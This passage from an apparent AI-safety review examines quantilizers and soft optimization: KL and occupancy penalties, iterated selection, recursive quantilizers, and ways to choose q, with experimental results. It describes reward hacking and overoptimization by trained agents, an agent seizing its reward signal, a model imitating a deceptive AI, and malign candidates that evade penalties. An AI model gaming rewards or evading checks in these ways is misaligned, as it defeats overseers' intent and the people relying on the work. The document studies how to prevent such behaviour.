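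For environments where the agent can't stay in one state, they group policies by the states that supply their reward. These groups of states can't overlap, and the agent is more likely to choose a policy that gets its reward from many states. They present this agent as a theoretical construction, since it would have to estimate the value of every stationary policy. The guarantee is also weak if the agent must spend most of its time travelling between rewarding states.

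They tested the simple agent on a small grid. The grid had one corrupt tile, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9. All other tiles gave 0.1. The table shows the agent's average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each, next to the result for Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much each action is worth. The last column gives the average true reward from picking with equal probability among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

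| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | Even pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

Both kinds of agent had an observed reward of about 0.9 in most of these tests, so someone watching only the reward signal could hardly have told them apart. The quantilizer's results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.45, as expected if the result of a run depends mostly on which tile the agent picks.

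The formula recommends δ = 0.8 for one corrupt tile in 25, and this was the worst setting when there was only one goal. But the formula assumes that at least five tiles have a true reward of 0.8 or more, and none of the grids had that many. (The paper leaves open how an agent might adjust δ for itself.)

### Limiting visits and limiting actions

Kosoy's analysis suggests that designers should limit where an agent goes as well as how unusual each of its actions is. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compared the two kinds of limit on trained agents. These agents maximized a flawed "proxy" reward minus a penalty for departing from a base policy (which corresponds to γ), so they weren't quantilizers.

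One penalty measured how much the agent's choice of action in each state differed from the base policy's. The other compared occupancy measures, the shares of time that the two policies spend in each state taking each action. For both, the researchers tried the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence, which is the average likelihood ratio under the new policy, minus 1. Chi-squared penalizes a very large ratio much more than KL does, because KL averages only the logarithm. It is also closer to a quantilizer's limit, since capping the ratio at 1/q keeps the chi-squared divergence at or below 1/q − 1.

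They proved a guarantee for the occupancy version. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and measure each reward's gain over the base policy in its own standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence))

With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, the last term is 0.6. A policy that improves the proxy by one standard deviation must then improve the true reward by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. The paper also proves that almost no limit on the agent's action probabilities can give such a guarantee.

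A simulation of diabetes treatment shows why. The proxy reward penalized the cost of insulin, so the policy learned to give slightly less at each decision. Its choices stayed close to the base policy's, but the small differences added up until the patient's glucose was typically far outside the healthy range. In the other simulations, a few autonomous cars regulated traffic, a government set lockdown rules in a pandemic, and a robot watered tomatoes in a small grid. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, with the chi-squared penalty at its best-performing strength.

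| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Penalizing occupancy was better in all four. In the glucose simulation, it achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward did, while the penalty on actions left the patient slightly worse off than the base policy. In the pandemic simulation, it achieved only a small part of the possible gain. When the researchers compared only states, not actions, the traffic result fell to −2.18, worse than with the penalty on actions and barely better than the base policy.

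The table's results are somewhat optimistic for every kind of penalty, because the researchers chose the best strength using the true reward, which designers don't have in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues also report that the occupancy penalties performed well over a wider range of strengths, which partly addresses this problem.

In a fifth experiment, on a language model, the two kinds of limit were equivalent because the training treated each response as a single decision. The chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base model. The researchers expected the two kinds of limit to differ once developers optimize models over multi-turn conversations or tool use.

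### When the base policy is only an imitation

All these methods compare the agent with a base policy, which in practice will often be a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a limit applied over the agent's whole lifetime may then offer little protection. They analyse a limit on total KL divergence from the imitator, which they describe as closely related to quantilizing. A q-quantilizer's KL divergence from γ is at most log(1/q), so a small q resembles a loose KL limit.

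Their argument starts with a careful imitator in a situation unlike any in its training data. It can't be sure how the people it imitates would behave, so it has to give some probability to things they would never do. If it follows the usual principle of preferring short explanations, it gives more of this probability to simple behaviours than to complicated ones. Maximizing a reward is simple to describe, even when the resulting actions are elaborate.

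The proof makes this precise for an idealized imitator that considers every computable model of human behaviour and halves a model's initial weight for each extra bit in its program. For any such model, and any kind of event that has not happened yet, there is a second model that behaves identically until the event and then pursues near-maximal values of a utility function U. If it takes Δ extra bits to describe the event, U and the search for a good policy, the second model starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two models, so when the event happens, the imitator still gives a probability of roughly 2^−Δ to near-maximal pursuit of U. An agent can therefore switch to that policy for a one-off penalty of about Δ bits, however long it then follows it.

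For a whole-policy quantilizer, this means that γ contains a maximizer. If Δ were 20, the maximizer's probability would be about one in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer would draw it at most about once in 10,000 runs, but one with q below a millionth might draw it every time. More training data would help very slowly. It uses up the simplest new events, so the next one takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

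The researchers looked for the same pattern in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The model wrote a student's side of a conversation, and an agent that started as a copy of it wrote the teacher's side. The agent's reward, between 0 and 1, depended on how positive a second program judged each of the student's replies to be. They built the agent so that its KL divergence from the original model could not exceed a fixed budget for the whole conversation of 256 tokens (pieces of words). They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats (units of KL using natural logarithms) and four with 10 nats, but discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

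With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, earning 0.5. The agent used many of its nats on the first few silences. After that, the original model predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it couldn't fully establish the pattern, but it still used nearly all of them moving towards it.

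A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and the researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher repeatedly saying nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people whose text the model had learned from. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7 per cent of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7 per cent.

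The researchers also lengthened the conversation without changing the total budget, which lowered the average divergence per token. Empty replies were still about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats, and became more frequent with 20. The average per step can be small even when one early change affects everything afterwards, so the researchers advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was a simple policy, but its simplicity did not come from maximizing the reward, so the claim that near-optimal policies are simple remains untested. The theorem also concerns an imitator that nobody could build, and a KL budget is looser than a quantilizer's cap. Despite these limits, the main difficulty for quantilizing remains, which is that an imitator can give a bad policy much more probability than people would.

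Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of models that are still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 2 per cent, 1 per cent and zero, the imitator gives it zero. As long as the set includes a correct model of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A cap of 1/q relative to the imitator would then also hold relative to the demonstrator, as the cost bound requires.

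These lowered probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the models disagree, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. The requests become rarer over time, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over an unlimited run. But nobody has found a tractable way to compute such an imitator, so the paper includes no experiments with it. An ensemble of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse using one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

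## Using a quantilizer's output as the next base distribution

An imitator's training data may include choices made by a quantilizer. Developers might train an imitator on a quantilizer's outputs, then use it as the base distribution γ for another quantilizer. Or people might adopt a quantilizer's suggestions, so that new records of human behaviour contain its choices. Either way, the next quantilizer selects from a distribution that an earlier one has narrowed.

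### Selecting from what is already selected

Suppose a second q-quantilizer uses the first one's output distribution as its base, and both rank actions by the same U. The first keeps the top q of γ's probability and divides the probabilities of the actions it keeps by q, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The second does the same to the first one's output. The actions that remain had a total probability of q² under γ, and the two divisions by q bring that total to 1. The result is exactly a q²-quantilizer on γ.

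By the same reasoning, r rounds produce a qʳ-quantilizer. Ten rounds at q = 0.5, each discarding only the worse half, leave the top 1/1,024 of the original base distribution. In the earlier example of a thousand equally likely actions, this is less than the probability of a single action, so the tenth agent is a maximizer and always takes the top action, which has a hidden cost of 1,000.

| Rounds at q = 0.5 | Actions left | Expected U | Expected hidden cost |
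|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 500 | 750.5 | 2 |
| 5 | about 31 | 984.9 | 32 |
| 9 | about 2 | 999.5 | 512 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first five rounds add about 484 to expected U and 31 to the expected cost, while the last five add 15 to expected U and 968 to the expected cost.

Best-of-N compounds in the same way. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that best-of-N sampling from a best-of-N distribution is the same as best-of-N² sampling from the original. Ten rounds of best-of-2 therefore amount to best-of-1,024. The method trains a language model to reproduce the best-of-N distribution of an anchor model, then replaces the anchor with the newly trained model and repeats. This makes heavy selection more practical, because drawing a few candidates and retraining takes less compute than drawing a thousand candidates for every answer.

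If designers change the utility function between rounds, the composition is no longer a quantilizer for any one of them, but the cap still multiplies. Each round can raise an action's probability by at most 1/q, so

Qᵣ(a) ≤ γ(a)/qʳ

expected hidden cost ≤ k/qʳ

Here Qᵣ is the distribution after r rounds, and k is still the average hidden cost under the original γ. The bound has the same form as the one for a sequence of decisions, though the agent carries out only one final action.

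Changing the utility function between rounds can waste the second round's selection or make it safer. Suppose the first round keeps the top tenth of actions by U and the second keeps the bottom tenth of those. The remaining actions lie between the 90th and 91st percentiles, so they are barely better than the worst action the first round accepted, yet each is 100 times as likely as under γ. If the second evaluator instead ranks the harmful action near the bottom, the second round removes it and the actual harm falls to zero. The bound doesn't fall, because it has to allow for harms that both evaluators miss.

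### Retraining on accepted outputs

Retraining on selected outputs does not always compound the selection. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) models a loop in which a language model answers questions, a filter keeps the answers that score at least τ, and the model trains on those. The filtered distribution is the old one restricted to passing answers and divided by the acceptance rate, so the acceptance rate corresponds to q. If training reproduced that distribution perfectly, every answer in the next round would also score at least τ, and the filter would have no further effect. Selection does compound under a rule that always keeps the best tenth of answers, because the pass mark rises every round.

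Even a fixed filter changes which errors remain. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) analyses a "student" model that learns from its own outputs after a verifier has filtered them. The loop removes errors that the verifier can detect and keeps the others. Suppose the student gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, and the verifier rejects 18 of them and accepts all the correct ones. Of the 82 accepted answers, 2 are wrong. A student that learned this distribution perfectly would have an error rate of 2.4 per cent instead of 20. But its undetectable errors would have risen from 2 per cent to 2.4, and the verifier would accept all its answers.

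If every round keeps the same fraction of outputs, undetectable errors could eventually make up the whole output. For example, if they started as 2 per cent of the base distribution and scored highest, and each round kept the best tenth, they would make up 20 per cent of the output after one round and all of it after two.

Whether repeated selection helps depends largely on how the scores relate to what people want. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a retrained model can still move towards users' real preferences if the selection scores correlate positively with them, while a negative correlation can push it away. This is somewhat reassuring if U is roughly accurate. However, a correlation measured on ordinary outputs may not hold among the top-scoring thousandth, and later rounds choose only among outputs like those.

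### True quality over several rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured true quality over four rounds of training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's preferences and then trains a language model to score well on it. The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality. The language model had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it was trained to score well on had 70 or 160 million.

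In each round, the latest language model wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large model labeled the better one. The researchers then trained a new small reward model on these labels and optimized the language model against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

True quality rose over the rounds, though for most methods the gains diminished after the third. The gap between the small reward models' scores and true quality tended to shrink, but every variant still showed some overoptimization after four rounds. Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting each round from the original model was robust but limited how far optimization could go, while models started from other points often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

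This experiment used reinforcement learning, not best-of-N, and corrected the reward model with fresh labels every round. It is therefore encouraging about repetition with an improving U, but provides little evidence about selecting repeatedly with the same flawed U. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a single long training run that is more informative about that case. Between steps 320 and 460, the model's rating from the reward model it was training against rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from a separate reference judge fell from 803 to 502. The paper treats this as a divergence between two automated judges and does not claim that people would have found the outputs worse.

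*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) isolates the selection step by leaving the model's weights unchanged. A small language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions for two text-classification tasks. The loop chose between versions using a selection set of examples, and the researchers checked the results on 600 other examples. Starting from a one-sentence instruction, the loop gained 37 to 39 percentage points on one task and 13 to 15 on the other. The first rewrite produced 90 to 112 per cent of the final gain, so later rounds added very little and sometimes made the results worse.

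The researchers then restarted from an instruction that was already good. With 16 selection examples, the selection score overstated the improvement by 16.3 points on one task and 11.5 on the other, compared with 1.4 and 1.5 points with 256 examples. They added this measure after planning the experiment, and the drop in their planned measure was smaller and statistically uncertain. The direction is still as expected, since an instruction can win by luck more easily on 16 examples than on 256. The error in U here was mostly noise, which more data can reduce, but more data of the same kind would not help with a harm that the score doesn't measure.

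### Does a generative model gain power without danger?

In July 2022 Adam Jermyn argued in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that selection makes an imitator both more powerful and more dangerous. He imagined a language model that writes what a good person would do about some task. With a single sample, the result is about as safe and as capable as a person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare under the base distribution γ.

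Drawing many samples and keeping the best makes both useful and dangerous rare outputs more likely. The model might imitate a biologist more able than any now alive, or a biologist on the best day of their career. It might also imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a good human biologist. Prompting for an exceptionally capable person has a similar effect without drawing many samples, since more capable people can also do more damage.

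Jermyn added that the method achieves little for the computation it uses. A thousand samples provide only about 10 bits of selection, and he suspected that developers would do better to train a larger model with the same computation. He acknowledged that he hadn't followed the part of Taylor's paper on "targeted impact", which is supposed to avoid the trade-off.

One respondent objected to the comparison on the grounds that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model, in cases where the base distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. On this view, the statistical trade-off matters less than whether γ was safe to begin with. I think the respondent is right about the purpose of quantilizing, and Jermyn is right that quantilizing gives no safety beyond that of γ. But Jermyn's trade-off is less strict than it sounds, because a harmful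 action that ranks in the middle becomes less likely under selection, and in the table above most of the gain in U comes long before most of the cost.

The same reply suggested avoiding the expense by training a student model on the filtered outputs. Another commenter proposed going further by feeding a model's outputs back into it during an online phase of training. The developers would keep asking for the work of a pretty good biologist, while the standard the model associated with "pretty good" gradually rose. The commenter did not know whether this would be safer than asking directly for superhuman work.

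Jermyn thought a gradual path might avoid a sudden switch from imitating people to imitating an AI, but this did not reassure him much, because a continuous path could also lead from an average person to a dangerous model. The composition result supports his caution. If retraining is perfect and the ranking doesn't change, ten rounds at q = 0.5 produce the same distribution as quantilizing once at q = 1/1,024. Going gradually can help only if something improves between rounds, for instance because people inspect the outputs and correct U.

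### Demski's recursive quantilizers

Abram Demski had suggested in 2018 that the system itself should make that improvement by learning γ. A quantilizer needs a γ that somebody trusts, and people may not know how to write one down. But learning γ involves a search among candidate distributions, and quantilizing was supposed to prevent hard searches by an imperfect standard. So the system should quantilize that search too, which requires a trusted distribution over distributions, and so on upwards. Demski hoped that a single learned idea of a reasonable way to proceed could serve at every level. The system would start out very unsure, optimize hardly at all, and ask people questions.

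His *Learning Normativity* (2020) sets out the wider problem of how to learn correct behaviour when no example, rule or score is fully reliable. His main example is language. Native speakers make mistakes and nobody can state all the rules of grammar, yet nearly everyone learns correct usage.

In the formal version, each candidate is a package containing an answer to the task, a utility function U, a trusted distribution γ and a value of q. The system draws three packages, takes U from the first, γ from the second and q from the third, and quantilizes to get a new package. Each round therefore selects a utility function as well as an answer, and the system continues until another round would leave the distribution of packages unchanged.

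Demski checked this design against nine criteria and found two serious failures. One was that the system could not reinterpret feedback. When people call something "weird", they may mean unusual or bad, and a good learner should be able to revise its interpretation later. In his model, the way a comment was translated into an update was permanently fixed, even if the system later learned a better way to interpret people.

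The other failure was that feedback did not properly reach the whole process. Malign packages in the initial distribution could choose successors that looked innocent but contained subtle bugs, and then disappear. Penalizing malign packages at the end would achieve nothing because none would be left. People could penalize them at the start, but the system would not generalize the penalty to the kind of reasoning that had produced them.

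*Recursive Quantilizers II* (December 2020) revises the design by replacing the packages with question-answering systems. People supply the first trusted distribution and utility function. In later rounds, one system proposes the utility function and another, drawn independently, proposes the distribution, so no system judges itself. The training data includes people's judgments of the process as well as the answers. People label source code and individual reasoning steps as acceptable or bad, and the systems learn to judge one another in the same way.

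This feedback is taken literally in the first round and may be interpreted more freely in later ones. If people label a behaviour as bad, systems that show it are removed in the first round, which gives people a lasting influence on the result. This works best if people give all their feedback before the first round. If they add it later, a system that has already been through several rounds may be confident that they are mistaken.

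Demski ended the post doubting that quantilizers were the right starting point. If the trusted distribution has a probability c of catastrophe, one round limits the risk to c/q, but repeated rounds seem to weaken this limit until it gives no protection. With c at one in 10,000 and q = 0.1, the limit reaches 100 per cent after four rounds. He saw a possible escape if each round made the system so much better at recognizing catastrophes that the risks added up to a small total. This condition is demanding because selection at q = 0.1 can multiply the remaining risk by ten, so to halve the risk each round, the system would first have to remove 95 per cent of it.

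He also worried that one badly chosen utility function could corrupt every later round. Many sets of values are internally consistent, but few resemble the values people intended. If q must be small enough to find a good system among random programs, c may well be larger than q, in which case the bound c/q guarantees nothing.

As remedies, he suggested sampling only small changes to a system that is already good, and stopping when no candidate clearly improves on the current one. Even a small change could be disastrous, for example if it altered the utility function to favour its own later reversal.

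A reviewer doubted that people could give useful feedback on ways of judging ways of judging. Demski answered that the system was meant to generalize from lower levels, and that lessons about manipulation, for example, should apply at every level. The reviewer preferred a less ambitious approach, such as an AI that falls back on a safe policy outside a list of approved situations, which people would extend over time.

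### Keeping the original bound

The simplest protection is to keep γ fixed, so that every quantilizer draws from the original distribution. Designers can still improve U, and can even learn it from reactions to the agent's earlier work. The proof uses U only to rank actions, so the expected hidden cost stays at or below k/q in every round.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image generation, illustrates a drawback of freezing the base distribution. Methods of this family train a model towards a distribution proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(reward/β). A fixed reference becomes a poor guide as the model moves away from it, so developers update the reference. But if they reset it to the newly trained model after each round, t rounds multiply the original probability by exp(t × reward/β),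 up to normalization, which is equivalent to reducing the penalty β to β/t. Zhu and colleagues keep updating the reference but add a second penalty for departing from the frozen pretrained model. They report less reward hacking, judged by preference measures not used in training. However, their penalty limits average drift, so it does not cap the increase in each output's probability as a quantilizer does.

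A frozen γ can also go out of date. If people adopt new tools or the agent changes its surroundings, the same actions may have different consequences. Designers then have to measure k again, even though the likelihood ratio is still at most 1/q.

Alternatively, designers can let γ change each round and track the total factor, which is the product of each round's 1/q. Three rounds that keep 50, 25 and 80 per cent of the outputs keep 10 per cent altogether, so the total factor is 10. A limit of 100 would allow six rounds at q = 0.5 but not a seventh. A laboratory can track this total if it records how it filtered each dataset and if retraining accurately reproduces the filtered distribution.

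It is much harder when the agent's outputs return through people. Suppose a share s of each new dataset comes from the latest quantilizer and the rest from people who still behave as γ describes. If R is the largest likelihood ratio of the current dataset relative to γ, the next one satisfies

new R ≤ (1 − s) + s × R/q

When s is below q, this settles at or below (1 − s)/(1 − s/q). With q = 0.1 and s = 0.05, the dataset's ratio never exceeds 1.9, and the agent's own ratio never exceeds 19. With s = 0.2, the limit on the dataset's ratio roughly doubles every round and passes 1,800 after ten. Fresh human data therefore preserves a bound only while the agent's share of the data is smaller than the fraction it selects, and designers would have to know that share. The agent must also not influence the people who supply the rest of the data, which becomes less plausible as its suggestions become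 more useful.

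## How the fraction q might be chosen and why no rule has settled it

The limit of k/q, and its multiplied versions for several decisions or several rounds of training, hold for any value of q. A smaller q brings more utility and a weaker guarantee, so designers have to trade one for the other. The natural rule is to pick the q with the best guaranteed result:

guaranteed value = (average U of the top fraction q) − k/q

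Suppose U is spread evenly between 0 and 100 under γ. The top fraction q then averages 100 − 50q, and the designers have to maximize 100 − 50q − k/q. Its derivative is −50 + k/q², which is zero when

q = √(k/50)

If k is 0.5, the best q is 0.1. The top tenth averages 95 and the expected hidden cost is at most 5, so the guaranteed value is 90. If k is 50 or more, the best q is 1, which means imitating γ. The guaranteed value is then zero or less, so an agent that can do nothing at no cost should do that instead.

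The rule is implicit in Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), where the limit on the average error in U determines the q of the best quantilizer.

Designers can also find the best q without calculus, by working down the ranking. Each further action lowers the average U of the top fraction, but it also lowers the likelihood ratio and therefore the possible hidden cost. Including the next action is worthwhile as long as its U is above the current guaranteed value. At the best q, the U of the action at the cut-off equals the guaranteed value, as in the example, where both are 90. With a large sample of scores from γ and a figure for k, designers could therefore find q by sorting the scores and applying this test.

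### Why the answer varies so much

The best q depends heavily on how U is distributed under γ. The next table compares three distributions, all with an average U of 50 and a k of 0.5, so imitation guarantees 49.5 in each.

| U under γ | Best q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 45 to 55 | 0.32 | 51.8 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 100 | 0.1 | 90 |
| Long upper tail (top fraction q averages 50/√q) | 0.0004 | 1,250 |

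When ordinary actions are all about equally good, the agent gains little by selecting among them. When a few actions under γ are far better than the rest, the rule favours a very small q. This is safe only if k is right, because some of those very high scores may be mistakes.

The rule also requires U and the hidden cost to be in the same units. Multiplying every value of U by ten doesn't change the ranking of actions, but if k stays at 0.5, it lowers the best q from 0.1 to about 0.03. Taylor's 2016 version avoids this problem because it defines the hidden cost as the gap between U and the true utility, so both have the same units. Designers who think of k as deaths or lost money have to decide how much U would make up for them.

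The best q also depends on the number of decisions. If an agent quantilizes n times and the hidden cost depends on the whole history, the limit becomes k/qⁿ. If U is again spread evenly from 0 to 100 at each decision and k is still 0.5 for the entire run, the best q is (k/50)^(1/(n+1)).

| Decisions | Best q | Guaranteed value per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 63.8 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 51.8 |

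If an agent kept q = 0.1 for ten such decisions, the upper bound on its hidden cost would be 5 billion. Drawing one complete plan for all ten decisions is better than either. The best q is then about 0.017, and the guaranteed value is about 69 per decision. If each decision has its own cost and γ is safe in every state the agent can reach, the best q stays at 0.1 however many decisions there are. So the designers must know how many decisions the agent will make and whether their costs interact, which is hard to know for an agent that runs indefinitely.

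### When U leaves out benefits as well

The formula assumes that everything U omits is harmful. Carey compared the worst cases of a quantilizer, an imitator that draws from γ, and a maximizer when U may also omit benefits. The designers know only that hidden costs minus hidden benefits average at most k under γ, and an adversary chooses the costs and benefits within that limit.

If no action has a hidden benefit above some ceiling, quantilizing still has the best guarantee, and designers can find the best q by adding the ceiling to k. With k = 0.5, raising the ceiling from 0 to 10 raises the best q in the evenly spread example from 0.1 to about 0.46 and lowers the guaranteed value from 90 to about 64. Once the ceiling reaches 49.5, the agent should imitate.

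Carey's second case has unlimited hidden benefits but a limit h on the hidden harm of any action. In the example, a maximizer guarantees 100 − h and an imitator guarantees 49.5, so maximizing is better if h is below 50.5 and imitation is better if h is above it. Carey proves that every other strategy guarantees at most a weighted average of these two figures, so no q strictly between 0 and 1 can beat both. A 0.1-quantilizer guarantees only 95 − h, because the adversary can give every action in the top tenth the full harm and balance the average with a huge benefit on an action the agent never takes.

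If harms and benefits are both unlimited, only an agent that imitates γ exactly has any guarantee. An agent that departs from γ must make some action more likely and another less likely. Suppose two actions each have a probability of 1 per cent under γ, and the agent takes the first 2 per cent of the time and never takes the second. A hidden harm of 1,000,000 from the first and an equal hidden benefit from the second cancel out under γ, but the agent's expected harm is 20,000. The adversary can make the hidden harm and benefit as large as it likes.

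Much real work seems closer to this last case than to Taylor's. A chemist who follows up an odd result may find a drug nobody was looking for, and an agent that favours the fastest experiments would follow up fewer odd results. For a narrow task, though, designers might reasonably argue that such unexpected benefits are small, or that ranking by U doesn't make them rarer. Carey concludes that quantilizing has a useful guarantee only when hidden benefits are bounded, but expects it to help in more cases in practice, for instance when U is close to the true objective.

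### Three tasks with a misleading score

Carey also trained quantilizers on recordings of people doing three simulated tasks. In each task the agent received a proxy score (U), while Carey judged it by the true score.

| Task | Recordings | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | −1 for every time step |
| Hopper: move a jointed robot forward | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Distance travelled plus time before the episode ends |
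| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for time spent between two bumpers |

The proxies are easy to exploit. A car can collect a high score by sitting on the right-hand hill without crossing the finish line, and a robot that leans as far forward as possible falls over. Carey trained a conventional reinforcement learner on each proxy, and all three learners got high proxy scores but low true scores.

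The quantilizers imitated only the recordings with the highest proxy scores. The paper plots their results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each value, although its description of the methods gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5. It has no table of the scores, and its text compares the agents only in general terms.

The quantilizers had better true scores than the reinforcement learner in all three tasks. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was also substantially better than the imitator, but larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong, since imitation was one of the baselines.

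Quantilizing did best at Hopper, which the theory would not lead one to expect. The quantilizing guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, the one task whose hidden costs are never negative. The Hopper result doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns the worst case. A more likely explanation is that forward lean went along with good performance in the human recordings, so the top recordings were better in both respects.

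The size of the datasets may also have mattered. One per cent of the recordings is about 38 for Hopper, 9 for Mountain Car and 4 for Video Pinball. A network that imitates four games of pinball is unlikely to reproduce the distribution that the theorem describes. One writer of an essay on risk-averse AI from Forethought, a research organization, has described how to train a quantilizer as an open problem. Designers who can't train an agent to match a chosen q gain little from calculating q precisely.

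The proxy scores would have been a poor basis for choosing q. In Mountain Car, the proxy score rose as q fell, so someone relying on it would have kept lowering q, but q = 1 had the best true score of the settings tested. Carey could see this only because each simulation also computed the true score.

### Counting the corrupt states

Everitt and colleagues set their threshold from the number of states with a false reward. If p is the share of states that are corrupt and x the share that the agent keeps as candidates, their assumptions guarantee a true reward per step of at least

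(1 − x) × (1 − p/x) = 1 + p − x − p/x

This is the same trade-off as before, with p in place of k, and the best x is √p. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the agent should choose among about the top 3 per cent.

The designers therefore need an upper limit on the number of corrupt states. They also need good states to be common, which they were not in the test with a single goal tile.

Everitt and colleagues also guessed how strict the threshold would need to be for two familiar problems. The boat that went round in circles scored only about 20 per cent more than boats that won the race, so an agent that gave up about 20 per cent of the score could choose at random from many winning strategies. An agent that can seize control of its own reward signal may get far more reward that way than by doing its intended task, so it would have to give up much more. But such strategies may also be rare,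 since overriding a sensor can take a very deliberate sequence of actions.

The paper ends with the question of when a "parameter free" agent could adapt its threshold. Such an agent could learn by exploring how many states have high observed rewards, but it could not learn from the observed rewards alone how many of those rewards are false. For that it would need another source of information, such as a supervisor who evaluates states from somewhere the designers know to be free of corruption. An adaptive threshold therefore seems possible only where people can check some of the rewards independently.

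### Working backwards from the error in U

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), Jeremy Gillen objected to choosing q from a limit on cost because designers don't know the cost function or how much cost would be too much. He proposed starting instead from how well the agent's idea of the goal predicts people's judgments in ordinary cases, which designers can measure.

In his model, every policy has a true utility between 0 and 1. The agent learns a probability distribution φ over that utility from examples that people have rated. The designers also have a generalization bound B, which is an upper limit on the average error of φ for policies drawn from γ. The error is −log φ(true utility), which is large when φ has low density at the true value. The designers can get the bound by holding back some of the rated examples during training, testing φ on them, and adding a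 margin for sampling error.

Gillen then extends q beyond quantilizers. Suppose the agent multiplies each policy's probability under γ by some weight L and rescales the results to add up to 1. He defines

q = (average of L under γ) / (largest value of L)

If L is 1 for the top tenth of policies and 0 for the rest, q is 0.1 as usual, but L can also vary smoothly. No policy becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the proof of the cost bound still works. Gillen uses the error of φ as the cost, after adding a constant C to keep it from being negative, and gets

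average error of φ under the agent's policies ≤ (B + C)/q − C

The agent considers every utility function that satisfies this limit and chooses the weights with the best worst case. A better φ has a smaller B, which permits a smaller q. The agent therefore optimizes harder as its knowledge of the goal improves, and stays close to γ when it knows little.

However, the limit loosens quickly as q falls. With B = 1 and C = 2, a q of 0.5 allows an average error of 4, and a q of 0.1 allows 28. Because the error is logarithmic, 28 corresponds to a density of less than one in a trillion on the true value, so φ could be almost useless for the policies the agent prefers. Gillen thinks it is right to assume the worst here, because an agent that optimizes harder selects more strongly for overestimates.

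Unlike Taylor's limit on the average gap, this kind of limit doesn't always lead to a quantilizer. In some of Gillen's examples the best distribution also leaves out the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are too noisy. Gillen found Taylor's proof only days before publishing and acknowledged that Taylor had already shown how to derive q from the average error.

His approach depends on the quality of the bound. He cites a theoretical bound of about 16 per cent for a program that recognizes handwritten digits, whose real error rate was about 1.8 per cent. In his own examples, he uses a bound more than ten times the true error. In the formula for evenly spread U, a k ten times too high would raise q about threefold, which is safe but loses the agent some utility.

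### How many samples to draw

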